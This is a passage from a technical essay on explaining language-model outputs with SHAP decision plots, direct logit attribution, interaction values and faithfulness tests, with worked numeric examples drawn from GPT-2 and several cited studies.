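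The paper also traces one review that the model confidently rated as helpful. A focus on ideas and arguments contributed +0.36, close inspection of the book +0.18 and the five-star rating +0.09. A decision plot would also need the base value and the remaining contributions. SHAP explains how the decision trees used the label "deep", but not why GPT-4.1-nano chose it, and a wrong label would still produce a readable row. Barlier and Skrlj therefore go too far in calling such a trace fully transparent.

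### Splitting a logit among layers

A language model's own output also splits into parts that recur in every prompt. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The final hidden state is therefore the token embedding plus everything that the layers added. Elhage and colleagues show that each attention output is in turn a sum over the layer's *attention heads*, which work in parallel. Leaving normalization aside, a token's logit splits the same way:

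z = w · e + Σ w · a_ℓ + Σ w · m_ℓ,

where w holds the token's output weights, e is the embedding at the last position, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the outputs of attention and the feed-forward block in layer ℓ. This is *direct logit attribution*. To explain the difference between two answers, we replace w with the difference between their output weights.

A model with 28 layers gets 57 rows, and they are the same for every prompt. If the rows follow the order of the layers, each point on the line between two layers is the logit that the hidden state at that depth would give.

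Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used direct logit attribution to study why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses words it was told to avoid, such as "Paris" when naming the capital of France. On 903 of the 2,500 prompts, the model had at least an 80% probability of giving the forbidden word without the instruction. With the instruction, the last feed-forward block added 9.7 to the word's logit when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it didn't. The last attention step subtracted 1.2 when the model obeyed and 0.8 when it didn't. Rana concludes that both components contribute to the failures, but that the feed-forward block contributes more. These are raw logits, so part of the 12.4 could be an increase that every word received equally.

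The rows show only direct effects. If an early layer computes the answer and a late layer writes it into the final hidden state, the answer is attributed to the late layer. To check the attributions, Rana replaced the hidden state at the answer's position with the one from a run without the instruction. This had almost no effect up to layer 17, because later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. In the successful cases, the effect was largest at the last layer, at +0.38 in probability. A large effect there is expected, because replacing the final hidden state replaces everything that determines the next token.

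Direct contributions from attention can also be traced back to parts of the prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits them by head and source position, then adds up the positions in each span of the prompt. A decision plot could then have one row for the system prompt and another for the user's message. Contributions from feed-forward blocks don't split this way and need their own row, whose value would be large if they contribute as much as they did in Rana's experiment.

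### What normalization does to the sum

Before computing logits, the model rescales the final hidden state to a standard size. Qwen's version divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each dimension by a fixed gain. Rana computed the divisor from the complete hidden state and used it for every component, so the contributions add up exactly to the logit. LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the mean and adds a constant vector, whose contribution can go into the base value.

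The sum is exact, but the individual terms no longer show the effect of removing a component. Suppose two components add (3, 0) and (0, 4) to the hidden state, the output weights are (1, 0), and all gains are 1. The full vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, so the logit is 3/3.54 = 0.85. Direct logit attribution assigns all of this logit to the first component. But removing the second component reduces the divisor to 2.12 and raises the logit to 1.41. The second component lowers the logit only because it makes the vector longer. If the empty hidden state has a logit of 0, the Shapley values are +1.13 and −0.28, which also sum to 0.85.

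This error can be large in real models. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the two calculations for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. Direct logit attribution missed the effect of removing a head's output by an average of 49% of the typical effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). They then replaced the changing divisor with a constant and fine-tuned the model to work without normalization, which cut the error to zero. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the altered models were overconfident, and a plot of one would explain the altered model, not the original. They have done this only for the GPT-2 family.

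### SHAP values for separate components

In *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong (2025) set out to apply SHAP to each component of a model separately. They used a BERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. A parser found the phrases in a sentence, the software replaced phrases with padding tokens, and SHAP computed one set of scores for the "embedding layer" and another for the "encoder layer". They added the two sets and displayed attention weights alongside them.

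In "Read the book, forget the movie!", the phrase "forget the movie" counts against a positive rating at the embedding layer and strongly in favour of one at the encoder layer. Thogesan and colleagues read this as sentiment developing from one layer to the next, but the method as described doesn't support that reading. For both layers, the software masks phrases in the input, runs the whole model and measures the change in its output, so the features are phrases in both cases. With the same output and masking, exact Shapley values would be identical for both layers. The differences must come from something else, such as a different output, different masking or estimation error, and the paper doesn't specify which.

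Adding the sets also misrepresents the model's prediction. If both explain the same output, which rises from −1 to +2, each set sums to 3 and the combined line ends at +5 instead of +2. If they explain different outputs, the sum explains the total of the two, which isn't the model's prediction. The phrases also overlap. "Forget the movie" and "the movie" are separate features, so a sum over phrases counts some words twice.

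The evaluation can't answer these questions. Thogesan and colleagues compared their charts with token-level SHAP on a few sentences and judged their own charts more informative, but used no human raters or quantitative test. They also say the method identifies sarcasm, but the model classified their sarcastic example as positive.

A layer's row can hold a Shapley value only if the layer itself is the player. The software would replace the layer's output with its average over other texts, run the later layers on the result, and record the final score for many combinations of layers. With 57 components, 50 random orders would take 2,802 runs of the model. The line would include effects that pass through later layers, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

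## Drawing the plot for a language model

SHAP's documentation contains all the numbers needed for a decision plot of a language model, but it doesn't include the plot. The notebook *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* gives GPT-2 the sentence "I know many people who are Russian." and seven other versions of it, each with a different nationality. It then uses teacher forcing to explain how likely "vodka" is in the continuation "They love their vodka!" GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its associations are little evidence about current models, but the same arithmetic works for any model that returns the necessary probabilities.

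### Eight prompts and one word

The eight prompts have the same eight rows: six words, the nationality and the full stop. The scores are in log-odds, the unit of SHAP's teacher-forcing class. With every row masked, "vodka" has log-odds of −9.297 for all eight prompts, so all the lines start there. The table shows two of the lines, with the rows in order of importance for "Russian".

| Row, from the bottom | "Russian", step | "Russian", position | "American", step | "American", position |
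|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | | −9.297 | | −9.297 |
| know | −0.013 | −9.310 | −0.055 | −9.352 |
| people | +0.021 | −9.289 | −0.430 | −9.782 |
| I | +0.036 | −9.253 | −0.094 | −9.876 |
| Full stop | +0.050 | −9.203 | +0.027 | −9.849 |
| who | −0.062 | −9.265 | −0.082 | −9.931 |
| many | −0.132 | −9.397 | −0.366 | −10.297 |
| are | −0.164 | −9.561 | −0.514 | −10.811 |
| Nationality | +2.648 | −6.913 | −0.519 | −11.330 |

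The published score for "Russian" is −6.915, and the gap of 0.002 comes from rounding. Using p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the probability of "vodka" rises elevenfold, from about 0.009% to 0.099%, but "vodka" is still a very unlikely word after "They love their". The probability falls to 0.001% for "American". A probability axis from 0 to 1 would squeeze all eight lines against its left edge, so this plot should stay in log-odds.

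The word "are" gets −0.164 in one prompt and −0.514 in the other. With the nationality masked, all eight prompts are identical, so the difference must come from coalitions that include the nationality. "Are" and "American" have a joint effect, and SHAP divides it between them.

The same thing happens in other rows. The two lines end 4.42 apart, and the nationality must cause the entire gap because nothing else differs between the prompts. Yet the nationality row accounts for only 3.17 of it. The seven rows whose text is the same in both prompts account for the other 1.25.

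| Nationality | Step in its own row | Sum of the other seven rows | End of the line | Probability of "vodka" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | +2.648 | −0.264 | −6.915 | 0.099% |
| Italian | +0.779 | −0.824 | −9.343 | 0.009% |
| German | +0.726 | −0.910 | −9.481 | 0.008% |
| Greek | +0.162 | −0.802 | −9.937 | 0.005% |
| Spanish | −0.028 | −0.922 | −10.247 | 0.004% |
| Indian | −0.666 | −1.200 | −11.163 | 0.001% |
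| Australian | −0.393 | −1.504 | −11.193 | 0.001% |
| American | −0.519 | −1.514 | −11.330 | 0.001% |

"Indian" has the most negative step of the eight, but three lines start from the same place and end within 0.17 of each other, with "American" the lowest. The ends of the lines are therefore a better basis for comparing nationalities than the nationality row. Another option is to keep the rest of the sentence fixed and make the nationality the only feature, which would put the whole gap of 4.42 in one row.

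The numbers in SHAP's notebook support the claim that "Russian" makes GPT-2 more likely to write "vodka" than the other seven nationalities do. This is narrower than the notebook's closing joke that Russians love their vodka. The numbers don't show whether "beer" became more likely too, but a plot of the difference between the scores for the two drinks would.

### From a set of prompts to a plot

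1. Write all the prompts from one template, and choose one response and one score for all of them.
2. List the rows, such as one for each field.
3. Choose how to remove a row, and score each prompt with every row removed. This gives the base values.
4. Compute the attributions with the same method and settings for every prompt. If the method returns token values, add up the signed values within each row.
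5. Score each complete prompt directly. Its base value plus its attributions should equal this score, within a tolerance for rounding or sampling error.
6. Put the attributions in a matrix with one line of numbers for each prompt, and draw the plot.
7. State the model, response, score, removal method and number of model calls in the caption.

Exact Shapley values for eight rows require 256 scores per prompt, or 2,048 for all eight nationalities. Half of the coalitions leave out the nationality, so they are the same for every prompt. Computing those 128 scores once reduces the total to 1,152.

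The check in step 5 needs a score from a separate run of the model. If the software calculates the "prediction" by adding up the attributions, the comparison will always succeed. This Python code runs the check on the published numbers and draws the two lines from the first table:

```python
import numpy as np
import shap

rows = ["know", "people", "I", "full stop",
        "who", "many", "are", "nationality"]
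values = np.array([
    [-0.013, 0.021, 0.036, 0.050, -0.062, -0.132, -0.164, 2.648],
    [-0.055, -0.430, -0.094, 0.027, -0.082, -0.366, -0.514, -0.519],
])
base = -9.297
measured = np.array([-6.915, -11.330])

assert np.allclose(base + values.sum(axis=1), measured, atol=0.005)
shap.plots.decision(base, values, feature_names=rows,
                    feature_order=None,
                    legend_labels=["Russian", "American"])
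```

The tolerance of 0.005 covers the worst case for ten numbers rounded to three decimals.

### Lines with different starting points

A plot can also show several competing answers to one prompt, with a line for each. But SHAP's function for plotting several outputs starts all the lines at the average of their base values, which can reverse the apparent effect of a prompt.

In the "Russian" example, the five tokens of "They love their vodka!" have base values between −9.297 for "vodka" and −3.667 for "their", with a mean of −6.246. The prompt raises the log-odds of "vodka" by 2.38, but on the combined plot the "vodka" line would start at that mean and end at −6.915, as if the prompt had made the word less likely.

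An extra row at the bottom, labelled "starting score", fixes this. It moves the "vodka" line from −6.246 to −9.297, and the eight real steps follow unchanged. The user has to set the row order by hand, because sorting by importance would probably move the extra row towards the top. Alternatively, every line can start at zero and end at the change in log-odds, with the final probabilities in the legend. This makes it easier to see what the prompt changed, but harder to see which answer is most likely than with the extra row.

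The answers should also be real alternatives. When GPT-2 continues a sentence about a herd of unicorns "living in a", SHAP lists "cave", "forest", "small" and "tiny" among the most likely next words. "Small" and "cave" aren't real alternatives, because the model might go on to write "small cave". If there are only two answers, a single line showing the difference between them is usually easier to read.

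Two versions of a model can also share a plot, since the same text gives them the same rows. *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning* (2024) compares models trained on balanced and imbalanced data by adding up the differences between their token attributions. The paper's base value is the probability that a model gives to a text of the same length made only of mask tokens, so it can change with the model and the length of the text. The difference between two models' predictions is the sum of the token differences plus the difference between their base values, so a decision plot would need the "starting score" row too.

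### Long prompts and repeated words

Long texts need fewer, larger rows, as a movie review in SHAP's *text plot* notebook shows. A BERT model gives the review a score of 3.633, from a base value of −2.171. The explainer leaves some passages whole, so there are 25 pieces with nonzero attributions. One of them, "Many of the jokes fall flat.", has an attribution of −0.775.

With one row per piece, the default limit of 20 rows would hide only −0.19 of the movement. A plot with one row per token would split each passage's attribution equally among its tokens, and the limit would hide −1.41. The line would then enter the lowest visible row at −3.58 instead of −2.17. The plot would show only three of the seven tokens in "Many of the jokes fall flat.", although the explainer never measured the tokens separately.

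SHAP's waterfall plot avoids this by grouping the smallest features in one row at the bottom. The decision-plot function has no such option, but the user can add up the remaining attributions and show them as one row labeled "all other text". If several prompts share the plot, that row has to combine the same features for every prompt.

Repeated words are another problem. The review has "is" before "very lovable" (+0.484) and again before "truly impressive" (+1.676). A plot of this review alone could label the rows "is (1)" and "is (2)". When SHAP summarizes many texts, it treats every occurrence of a token as the same feature, so "a" ranks high partly because it is so common. Ranking tokens by their largest effect in any one text changes the order. With either ranking, the role of "is" still varies between texts, so template fields remain the safer rows for a decision plot.

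### Row order, scale and error bands

SHAP's default row order can change when the user adds prompts. The word "people" is in the second row from the bottom when the plot shows only the "Russian" prompt, but in the fifth when it shows all eight nationalities, because "people" matters more in the "American" and "Australian" prompts. Separate plots therefore need the same fixed row order and axis limits.

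The decision plot fits its axis limits to the lines by default, so a prompt that barely changes the score can seem to have a dramatic effect when plotted alone. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight participants said that SHAP's visualizations confused them and that the inconsistent scales had misled them. SHAP drew long bars even when every feature had a small effect.

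The function doesn't draw error bands, but they are easy to calculate:

1. Repeat the estimate 20 times with different random samples.
2. For each repeat, calculate the line's position after every row, using the same row order each time.
3. Shade the area between the second-lowest and second-highest positions in each row, which covers the middle 90% of the repeats.

Adding up the rows' standard errors would give the wrong band, because errors in different rows are correlated. A simpler option is to draw all 20 repeats as faint lines.

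The band closes at both ends if the randomness comes only from sampling permutations and the scores are fixed. If the scores come from newly sampled responses in each repeat, as in the random case that *llmSHAP* studies, the base value and the final score vary too, so the band should stay open at both ends.

### What the path does not show

The plotting function makes the line by adding up finished attributions, and the model never goes through the positions in between. But the line looks like a process that unfolds from bottom to top, and some descriptions encourage that reading. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) describes the prediction as evolving while "features are considered sequentially", and SHAP's notebook introduces decision plots as showing how models make decisions.

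Putting the rows in sentence order doesn't change this. For "Russian", the line would then be at −9.611 after "are", compared with −9.561 in the table, which is sorted by importance. Neither number is GPT-2's score for "I know many people who are". GPT-2 calculates the score for "vodka" at the position of the last word before it, "their", when the whole prompt is already available. A large step at "Russian" therefore doesn't mean that the model's prediction changed when it reached that word, and three turns in a line don't mean three steps of reasoning.

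To measure how the score changes as the sentence grows, one can score the prompt with only "I" unmasked, then "I know", then "I know many", and so on. Every point on the resulting line would be a real output of the model. But the steps would not be Shapley values, because they would come from a single order of unmasking. Even this line would show responses to nine different inputs rather than stages in processing one input.

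Following the processing itself requires looking inside the model. In *Semantic Pathway*, Singh and Mueller draw lines that follow a token's hidden state through GPT-2's 12 layers. They reduce each state from 768 numbers to two with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar states close together. The paths changed gradually in the early layers and turned sharply at the last one. The points do correspond to successive states of the model, but t-SNE can distort distances, so Singh and Mueller advise reading the paths only qualitatively. Unlike in a decision plot, the length of a segment does not represent a contribution to the output.

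### Published examples that come close

Nobody seems to have published a decision plot of a language model. Most published plots show models trained on tabular data. For example, *Interpretable machine learning framework to predict gout associated with dietary fiber* plots 200 predictions from an ensemble of decision trees. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* covers language models, but its decision plot is of California house prices.

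Several studies have data suited to decision plots but use other charts. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* (2026) explains a CodeLlama-7B classifier that compares proposed code changes with the issues they are meant to address. The classifier's features are named fields, and it has two yes-or-no outputs, so each output could have its own decision plot. The paper uses beeswarm plots instead, which show each field's attributions as a row of dots, one per case. These plots show how widely a field's effect varies, but they don't connect the dots that belong to one case, so the reader can't see whether another field cancelled a large effect in that case.

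*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares three language models with LightGBM, a decision-tree method, on loan data. Higher interest rates raised LightGBM's predicted probability of full repayment but lowered it for all three language models. If all the attributions were in the same unit, a decision plot for one applicant would show LightGBM's line moving in the opposite direction from the language models' lines at the interest-rate row.

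*Explainable text-tabular models for predicting mortality risk in companion animals* adds up token attributions within each field, as a decision plot requires. It then takes absolute values and adds the results for "alive" and "dead", which works for ranking fields but loses the direction of each step. A decision plot would use the signed sums for one label.

Delphi-2M, the model in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, may be the easiest case. It predicts the next event in a person's medical history, and its tokens are health events instead of pieces of words, so a row for a diagnosis would mean the same thing for everyone. The researchers replaced removed events with a "no event" token that the model had seen in training, which avoids much of the trouble with unfamiliar masks. They replaced a person's sex with the opposite sex, so the row for sex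 would show the difference between the sexes rather than the effect of leaving sex out. They explained logits, but a decision plot would be easier to interpret with log-odds or a difference between two outcomes.

### When another display works better

| What the reader wants to know | Suitable display |
|---|---|
| Why several prompts with the same fields got different scores | Decision plot |
| Why one prompt got its score | Waterfall plot |
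| Which passages in a long text mattered | Highlighted text |
| Which input words supported which output words | Heatmap |
| How a field's effect varies across thousands of prompts | Beeswarm plot |

A waterfall plot shows the same sum as a decision plot with one line, but draws each attribution as a separate bar. With a single prompt, there are no other lines to compare, and the bars make the size of each attribution easier to see. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) points out that the standard waterfall plot needs a single output, then proposes a version for several classes.

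Highlighting keeps the words in context, which matters when the meaning depends on a whole sentence. Horovicz and Goldshmidt display TokenSHAP's results this way, with color for the sign and intensity for the size. But readers can't add up shades of red and blue. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) also found that a word's length and frequency affected how important readers thought the highlighting showed it to be. A decision plot gives every word a row of the same height, which might reduce the effect of length, although the study compared highlighting with bar charts, not decision plots.

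Readers often prefer highlighting to bars, although people generally judge lengths more accurately than colors. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), readers rated colored backgrounds as more helpful than bars for systematic reviews of medical research (2.58 against 1.75) and found bars the most frustrating display. The displays showed attention weights, so the ratings may not apply to SHAP values.

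In *BERT meets Shapley*, Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues (2021) tried to combine the two approaches by placing vertical bars in sentence order above colored text. In a survey of 38 people, mostly researchers and PhD students, their layout scored 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for LIME's display and 2.42 for SHAP's arrow-style plot. But LIME came first in the overall ranking, with 54% of the votes to 40% for their layout. All the ratings were for one example sentence and measured preference rather than understanding.

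*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that comprehension and trust were inversely related when people looked at explanations of biased models. The study included SHAP's waterfall and force plots but not its decision plot, so how well people understand decision plots is still an open question.

For a translation or a summary, a heatmap can show the attributions for each output word separately instead of adding them into one score. SHAP's interactive version lets the user select an output word, such as "madre" in a Spanish translation, and see which English words supported it. It uses the same color scale for every output word but may group the input into different passages for each. Anyone who turns these attributions into a decision plot should first define one set of rows for all the lines.

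## Testing whether the attributions describe the model

A decision plot of a language model can pass the additivity check and still be misleading. The check doesn't test whether the attributions predict how the output changes when someone edits the prompt, or whether they help a reader understand the model. Testing the first requires more model calls, and testing the second requires experiments with people.

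### Predicting the score of a masked prompt

One demanding test of faithfulness treats the attributions as predictions. If only the parts in coalition S stay in the prompt, the additive formula predicts a score equal to the base value plus the attributions of those parts. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, compare such predictions with the model's actual scores:

R² = 1 − Σ [prediction(S) − v(S)]² / Σ [v(S) − v̄]²,

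where v̄ is the average score. In principle the sums run over all coalitions, but for long texts Kang and colleagues use 10,000 random ones. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and anything worse than that gives a negative number.

The exact Shapley values for "not bad" do worse than guessing the average.

| Words present | Actual score | Score predicted from the Shapley values |
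|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −1 | +1 |
| "bad" | −2 | 0 |
| "not bad" | +1 | +1 |

The predictions are right at both ends of the line, as additivity guarantees, but off by two points in between, so R² is 1 − 8/5 = −0.6. For applicant A's loan prompt, R² is 0.46. The additive formula with the smallest squared error would predict partly masked prompts best, with an R² of 0.84, but its line would run from −1.4 to +1.3 instead of the correct −1.0 to +2.0.

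Kang and colleagues ran the test on a DistilBERT classifier of movie reviews, with words as features, and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that answered questions about several articles, with sentences as features. Their own method, SPEX, also models interactions.

| Text | SHAP | LIME | Banzhaf values | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews of 32–63 words | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
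| Reviews of 256–511 words | −6.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Reviews of 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Articles of 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

They find SHAP's poor results unsurprising, because Shapley values are only meant to add up to the output for the full text. Some of the error in the longest reviews may also come from KernelSHAP's sampling. The test favours the Banzhaf values because they come from a regression on the same kind of random masks. These masks also remove about half the text, while a reader of a decision plot is more likely to wonder what would happen without one sentence. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to add up a few steps of a decision plot to predict the score of a shortened prompt.

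### Deletion, insertion and planted text

A deletion test removes the highest-ranked parts first and measures how far the score falls. An insertion test starts from the baseline prompt and adds the highest-ranked parts first. For applicant A, deleting income, then debt, then purpose lowers the score from +2.0 to −0.4, then −0.8, then −1.0. Inserting them in the same order raises it from −1.0 to −0.2, then +0.6, then +2.0.

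Both tests check only the ranking of the attributions. Attributions of 14, 10 and 6 would give the same curves as 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6, even though the decision-plot line would end at +29. MExGen's evaluation was a deletion test, so it has the same limitation.

If two passages state the same fact, deleting one may not change the answer, so a deletion test can penalize a method that correctly ranks both passages highly. An insertion test handles this case better because inserting the first passage raises the score immediately. Both tests produce text that is unfamiliar to the model, and they favour attributions computed with the same kind of masking as the test. Repeating the test with a different removal method is an easy safeguard.

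Planted-text tests add a sentence that should make no difference and check that it gets almost no credit. FeatureSHAP and TokenSHAP were both tested this way. However, a sentence that is irrelevant to a person can still affect the model, for example by making it less confident. The tester should therefore score several coalitions with and without the planted sentence before blaming the attribution method. Passing the test is also only weak evidence that the attributions describe the model, because a method can give an obviously irrelevant sentence almost no credit and still divide the credit between income and debt badly.

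### Known answers and repeated runs

In other tests, the researcher knows in advance which parts should matter. In HotpotQA, the set of questions about several articles, people have labelled the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of the labelled sentences than two other interaction methods and used far fewer masked prompts. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was between the three labelled sentences.

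The labels record what a person needs to answer, though, and a model may answer from memory or from a single revealing sentence. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also points out that the annotators marked text without indicating how the pieces combine, while SPEX returns combinations. The labels therefore can't confirm that the model combined the sentences in the way SPEX reports.

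A stricter test puts a simple rule in the prompt, such as "Answer Yes if the debt is below $10,000 and No otherwise." The tester first varies the income and purpose to confirm that the model follows the rule. If it does, debt should receive nearly all the attribution. The test shows clearly whether the method works for a simple rule, but a method that passes may still fail when the model combines several fields.

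Repeating the analysis with new random samples tests whether the plot is stable. A plot whose largest step changes from run to run isn't much use, but a stable plot can also be wrong. For example, a method that always assigned a third of the total rise to each of the three loan fields would be perfectly stable and additive, but its plots would not show how the model uses those fields.

### Language models on financial tables

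*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest case to ordinary tabular SHAP. Each prompt contained the feature names and values from a row of a financial table and a request for a probability.

| Outcome to predict | Cases | Share with the outcome | Numeric features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Polish company goes bankrupt within a year | 7,027 | 3.9% | 20 |
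| A borrower fully repays a loan | 79,206 | 80.3% | 12 |
| A Hong Kong financial licence isn't renewed within a month | 23,001 | 2.1% | 15 |

The output was the probability that the model wrote in its response, not one computed from its logits. This gives one number per row and works with any model that returns text. But if a model tends to write round numbers, a field that slightly shifts the model's underlying probabilities may get an attribution of zero.

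The researchers explained 250 rows from each dataset with SHAP's permutation method. To mask a feature, the software replaced it with values from five typical rows, found by clustering, and averaged the results. With four permutations and 21 features, they estimated 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls per row, or about 1.32 million calls for the whole study. That seems too low, because their own rule of thumb is that each permutation needs about twice as many masked versions as there are features, which gives 4 × 42 × 5 = 840 calls per row.

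AlMarri and colleagues then asked each model whether each feature's impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative, using a separate prompt for each feature. They compared each answer with the correlation between that feature's values and its SHAP values, counting correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. The table gives the agreement and the AUC, both averaged over the three datasets. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

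| Model | AUC | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, answer with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.637 | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.551 | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.614 | 28.9% | 37.2% |

Random answers would agree about 33% of the time. When the models were asked for a reason, agreement rose in only seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset and fell in four, although AlMarri and colleagues call the improvement consistent. On the licence data, Llama and Qwen had AUCs of 0.439 and 0.433, below the 0.5 expected by chance, but the paper describes the predictions as consistently better than chance.

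In two of the clearest disagreements, Qwen and Mistral each called their most important bankruptcy feature positive, but the feature's SHAP values fell sharply as its value rose. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their outputs on words in the feature names, such as "profit", and suggest replacing the names with neutral labels to reduce this bias.

The language models also differed from LightGBM, the decision-tree method trained on the data. Kendall's τ compares two rankings and ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. The average τ between a language model's feature ranking and LightGBM's was 0.04 for bankruptcy, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences. The direction of a feature's effect matched for 55% to 60% of features, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

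These results are good evidence against labeling rows in a decision plot with a language model's own account of a feature. They are weaker evidence about the SHAP values, because the study uses those values as the standard and reports no deletion or additivity test of them. The question to the models was also ambiguous, because it asked about a feature's impact on the task rather than on the model's own predictions. A feature that helps at moderate values and hurts at extreme ones could count as neutral despite its large effect. The disagreement with LightGBM doesn't show that either set of attributions is wrong, because two models can predict in different ways. All four language models are small and date from 2024, so newer models might describe themselves better.

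### What one line hides

The scores for "not bad" split into −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +4 for the two words together, but the decision plot shows only +1 and 0. A *Shapley interaction value* puts the joint effect back. For features i and j, it starts from the difference

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

which measures how much the effect of j changes when i is also present. The interaction value φᵢⱼ is the weighted average of this difference over all coalitions S of the other features, with weights |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)!. "Not bad" has no other features, so its interaction value is 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = +4.

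A decision plot can have a row for each pair, as in the census example with 78 rows. Each feature's own row then shows its Shapley value minus half of its interaction values. "Not" gets 1 − 2 = −1, "bad" gets 0 − 2 = −2, and the pair gets +4. The line still ends at +1, but the reader can see that "bad" is unfavourable by itself.

Pair rows are less clear when three features interact. For applicant A they would be:

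| Row | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Income | +0.6 |
| Debt | +0.2 |
| Purpose | 0.0 |
| Income and debt | +1.0 |
| Income and purpose | +0.6 |
| Debt and purpose | +0.6 |

These values add up to the full rise of 3.0. Purpose has a value of 0 in its own row, although adding it to the empty application raises the score by 0.2. Income and purpose have a value of +0.6 as a pair, although they have no joint effect when the debt is missing. Both discrepancies arise because the three-way interaction of 1.2 has no row of its own and is spread over the other rows. Adding a row for every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 features have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

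### Finding the few interactions that matter

SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter and searches for those. It writes the value function as a Fourier sum,

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T),

where T runs over all sets of features and F(T) is the coefficient of that set. For "not bad", the coefficients are −0.5 for the empty set, −0.5 for "not", 0 for "bad" and +1 for the pair.

Kang and colleagues give a formula for converting these coefficients to Shapley values:

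φᵢ = −2 Σ F(T)/|T|,

where the sum includes only sets T that contain i and have an odd number of members. The pair has the largest coefficient of the four, yet it doesn't enter either word's Shapley value. A set with an even number of members adds the same amount to the score when every feature is present as when none is. It therefore contributes nothing to the rise from the base value to the prediction, which is all that Shapley values divide up.

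SPEX finds the large coefficients with a technique from digital communications:

1. It chooses masks according to an error-correcting code, so that the scores combine many coefficients into a manageable number of sums.
2. If one large coefficient dominates a sum, the pattern of its sign changes across related masks identifies the features involved.
3. SPEX subtracts that coefficient from the other sums and repeats the search.

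The number of masked prompts grows slowly with the number of features. The main setting uses 21,504 for 12 to 36 features, 31,488 for 93 to 215 and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992. A smaller setting uses one sixteenth as many. For 14 or fewer features, the main setting uses more masked prompts than there are coalitions, so scoring every coalition would be simpler.

One case study used a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative values to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, namely both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. This explanation is more informative than the SHAP values, but it is still a hypothesis.

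Directly editing the input gives better evidence than any plot, and Kang and colleagues also tested an edit on a small Llama model. SPEX gave negative values to many words in the last sentence, a remark about not having stretched before pulling the lever. Removing that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% (over 1,000 runs of the original version) to 20.8%. This was surprising because the sentence gives an extra reason for the correct answer.

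*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by using another regularity. When a large group of features interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. ProxySPEX scores randomly masked prompts, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the scores, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on reviews and image captions.

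The tests used reviews and passages of 256 to 512 words and articles of 64 to 128 sentences. With n features, ProxySPEX used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masked prompts, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word review. Its predictions were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls, but ran only about three times as fast on reviews and five times as fast on image captions, partly because training the trees takes time. For the question-answering tasks, the main text lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models but the appendix lists a 3-billion-parameter one, so it isn't clear which model produced those results.

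The savings depend on the regularity. Butler and colleagues found that the trees did poorly on artificial functions in which groups of five features interacted but the smaller groups within them didn't. They also acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single attributions.

Both methods describe a simplified copy of the model, and an R² of 0.76 leaves 24% of the variation unexplained. A decision plot built from the copy would end at the copy's prediction for the full prompt, so it would need an extra row to reach the model's actual output. The interactions also differ from prompt to prompt. They are therefore most useful for checking a plot with ordinary rows. If a feature's row is near zero but the feature has strong interactions, the caption should mention them.

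### Do Shapley values measure importance?

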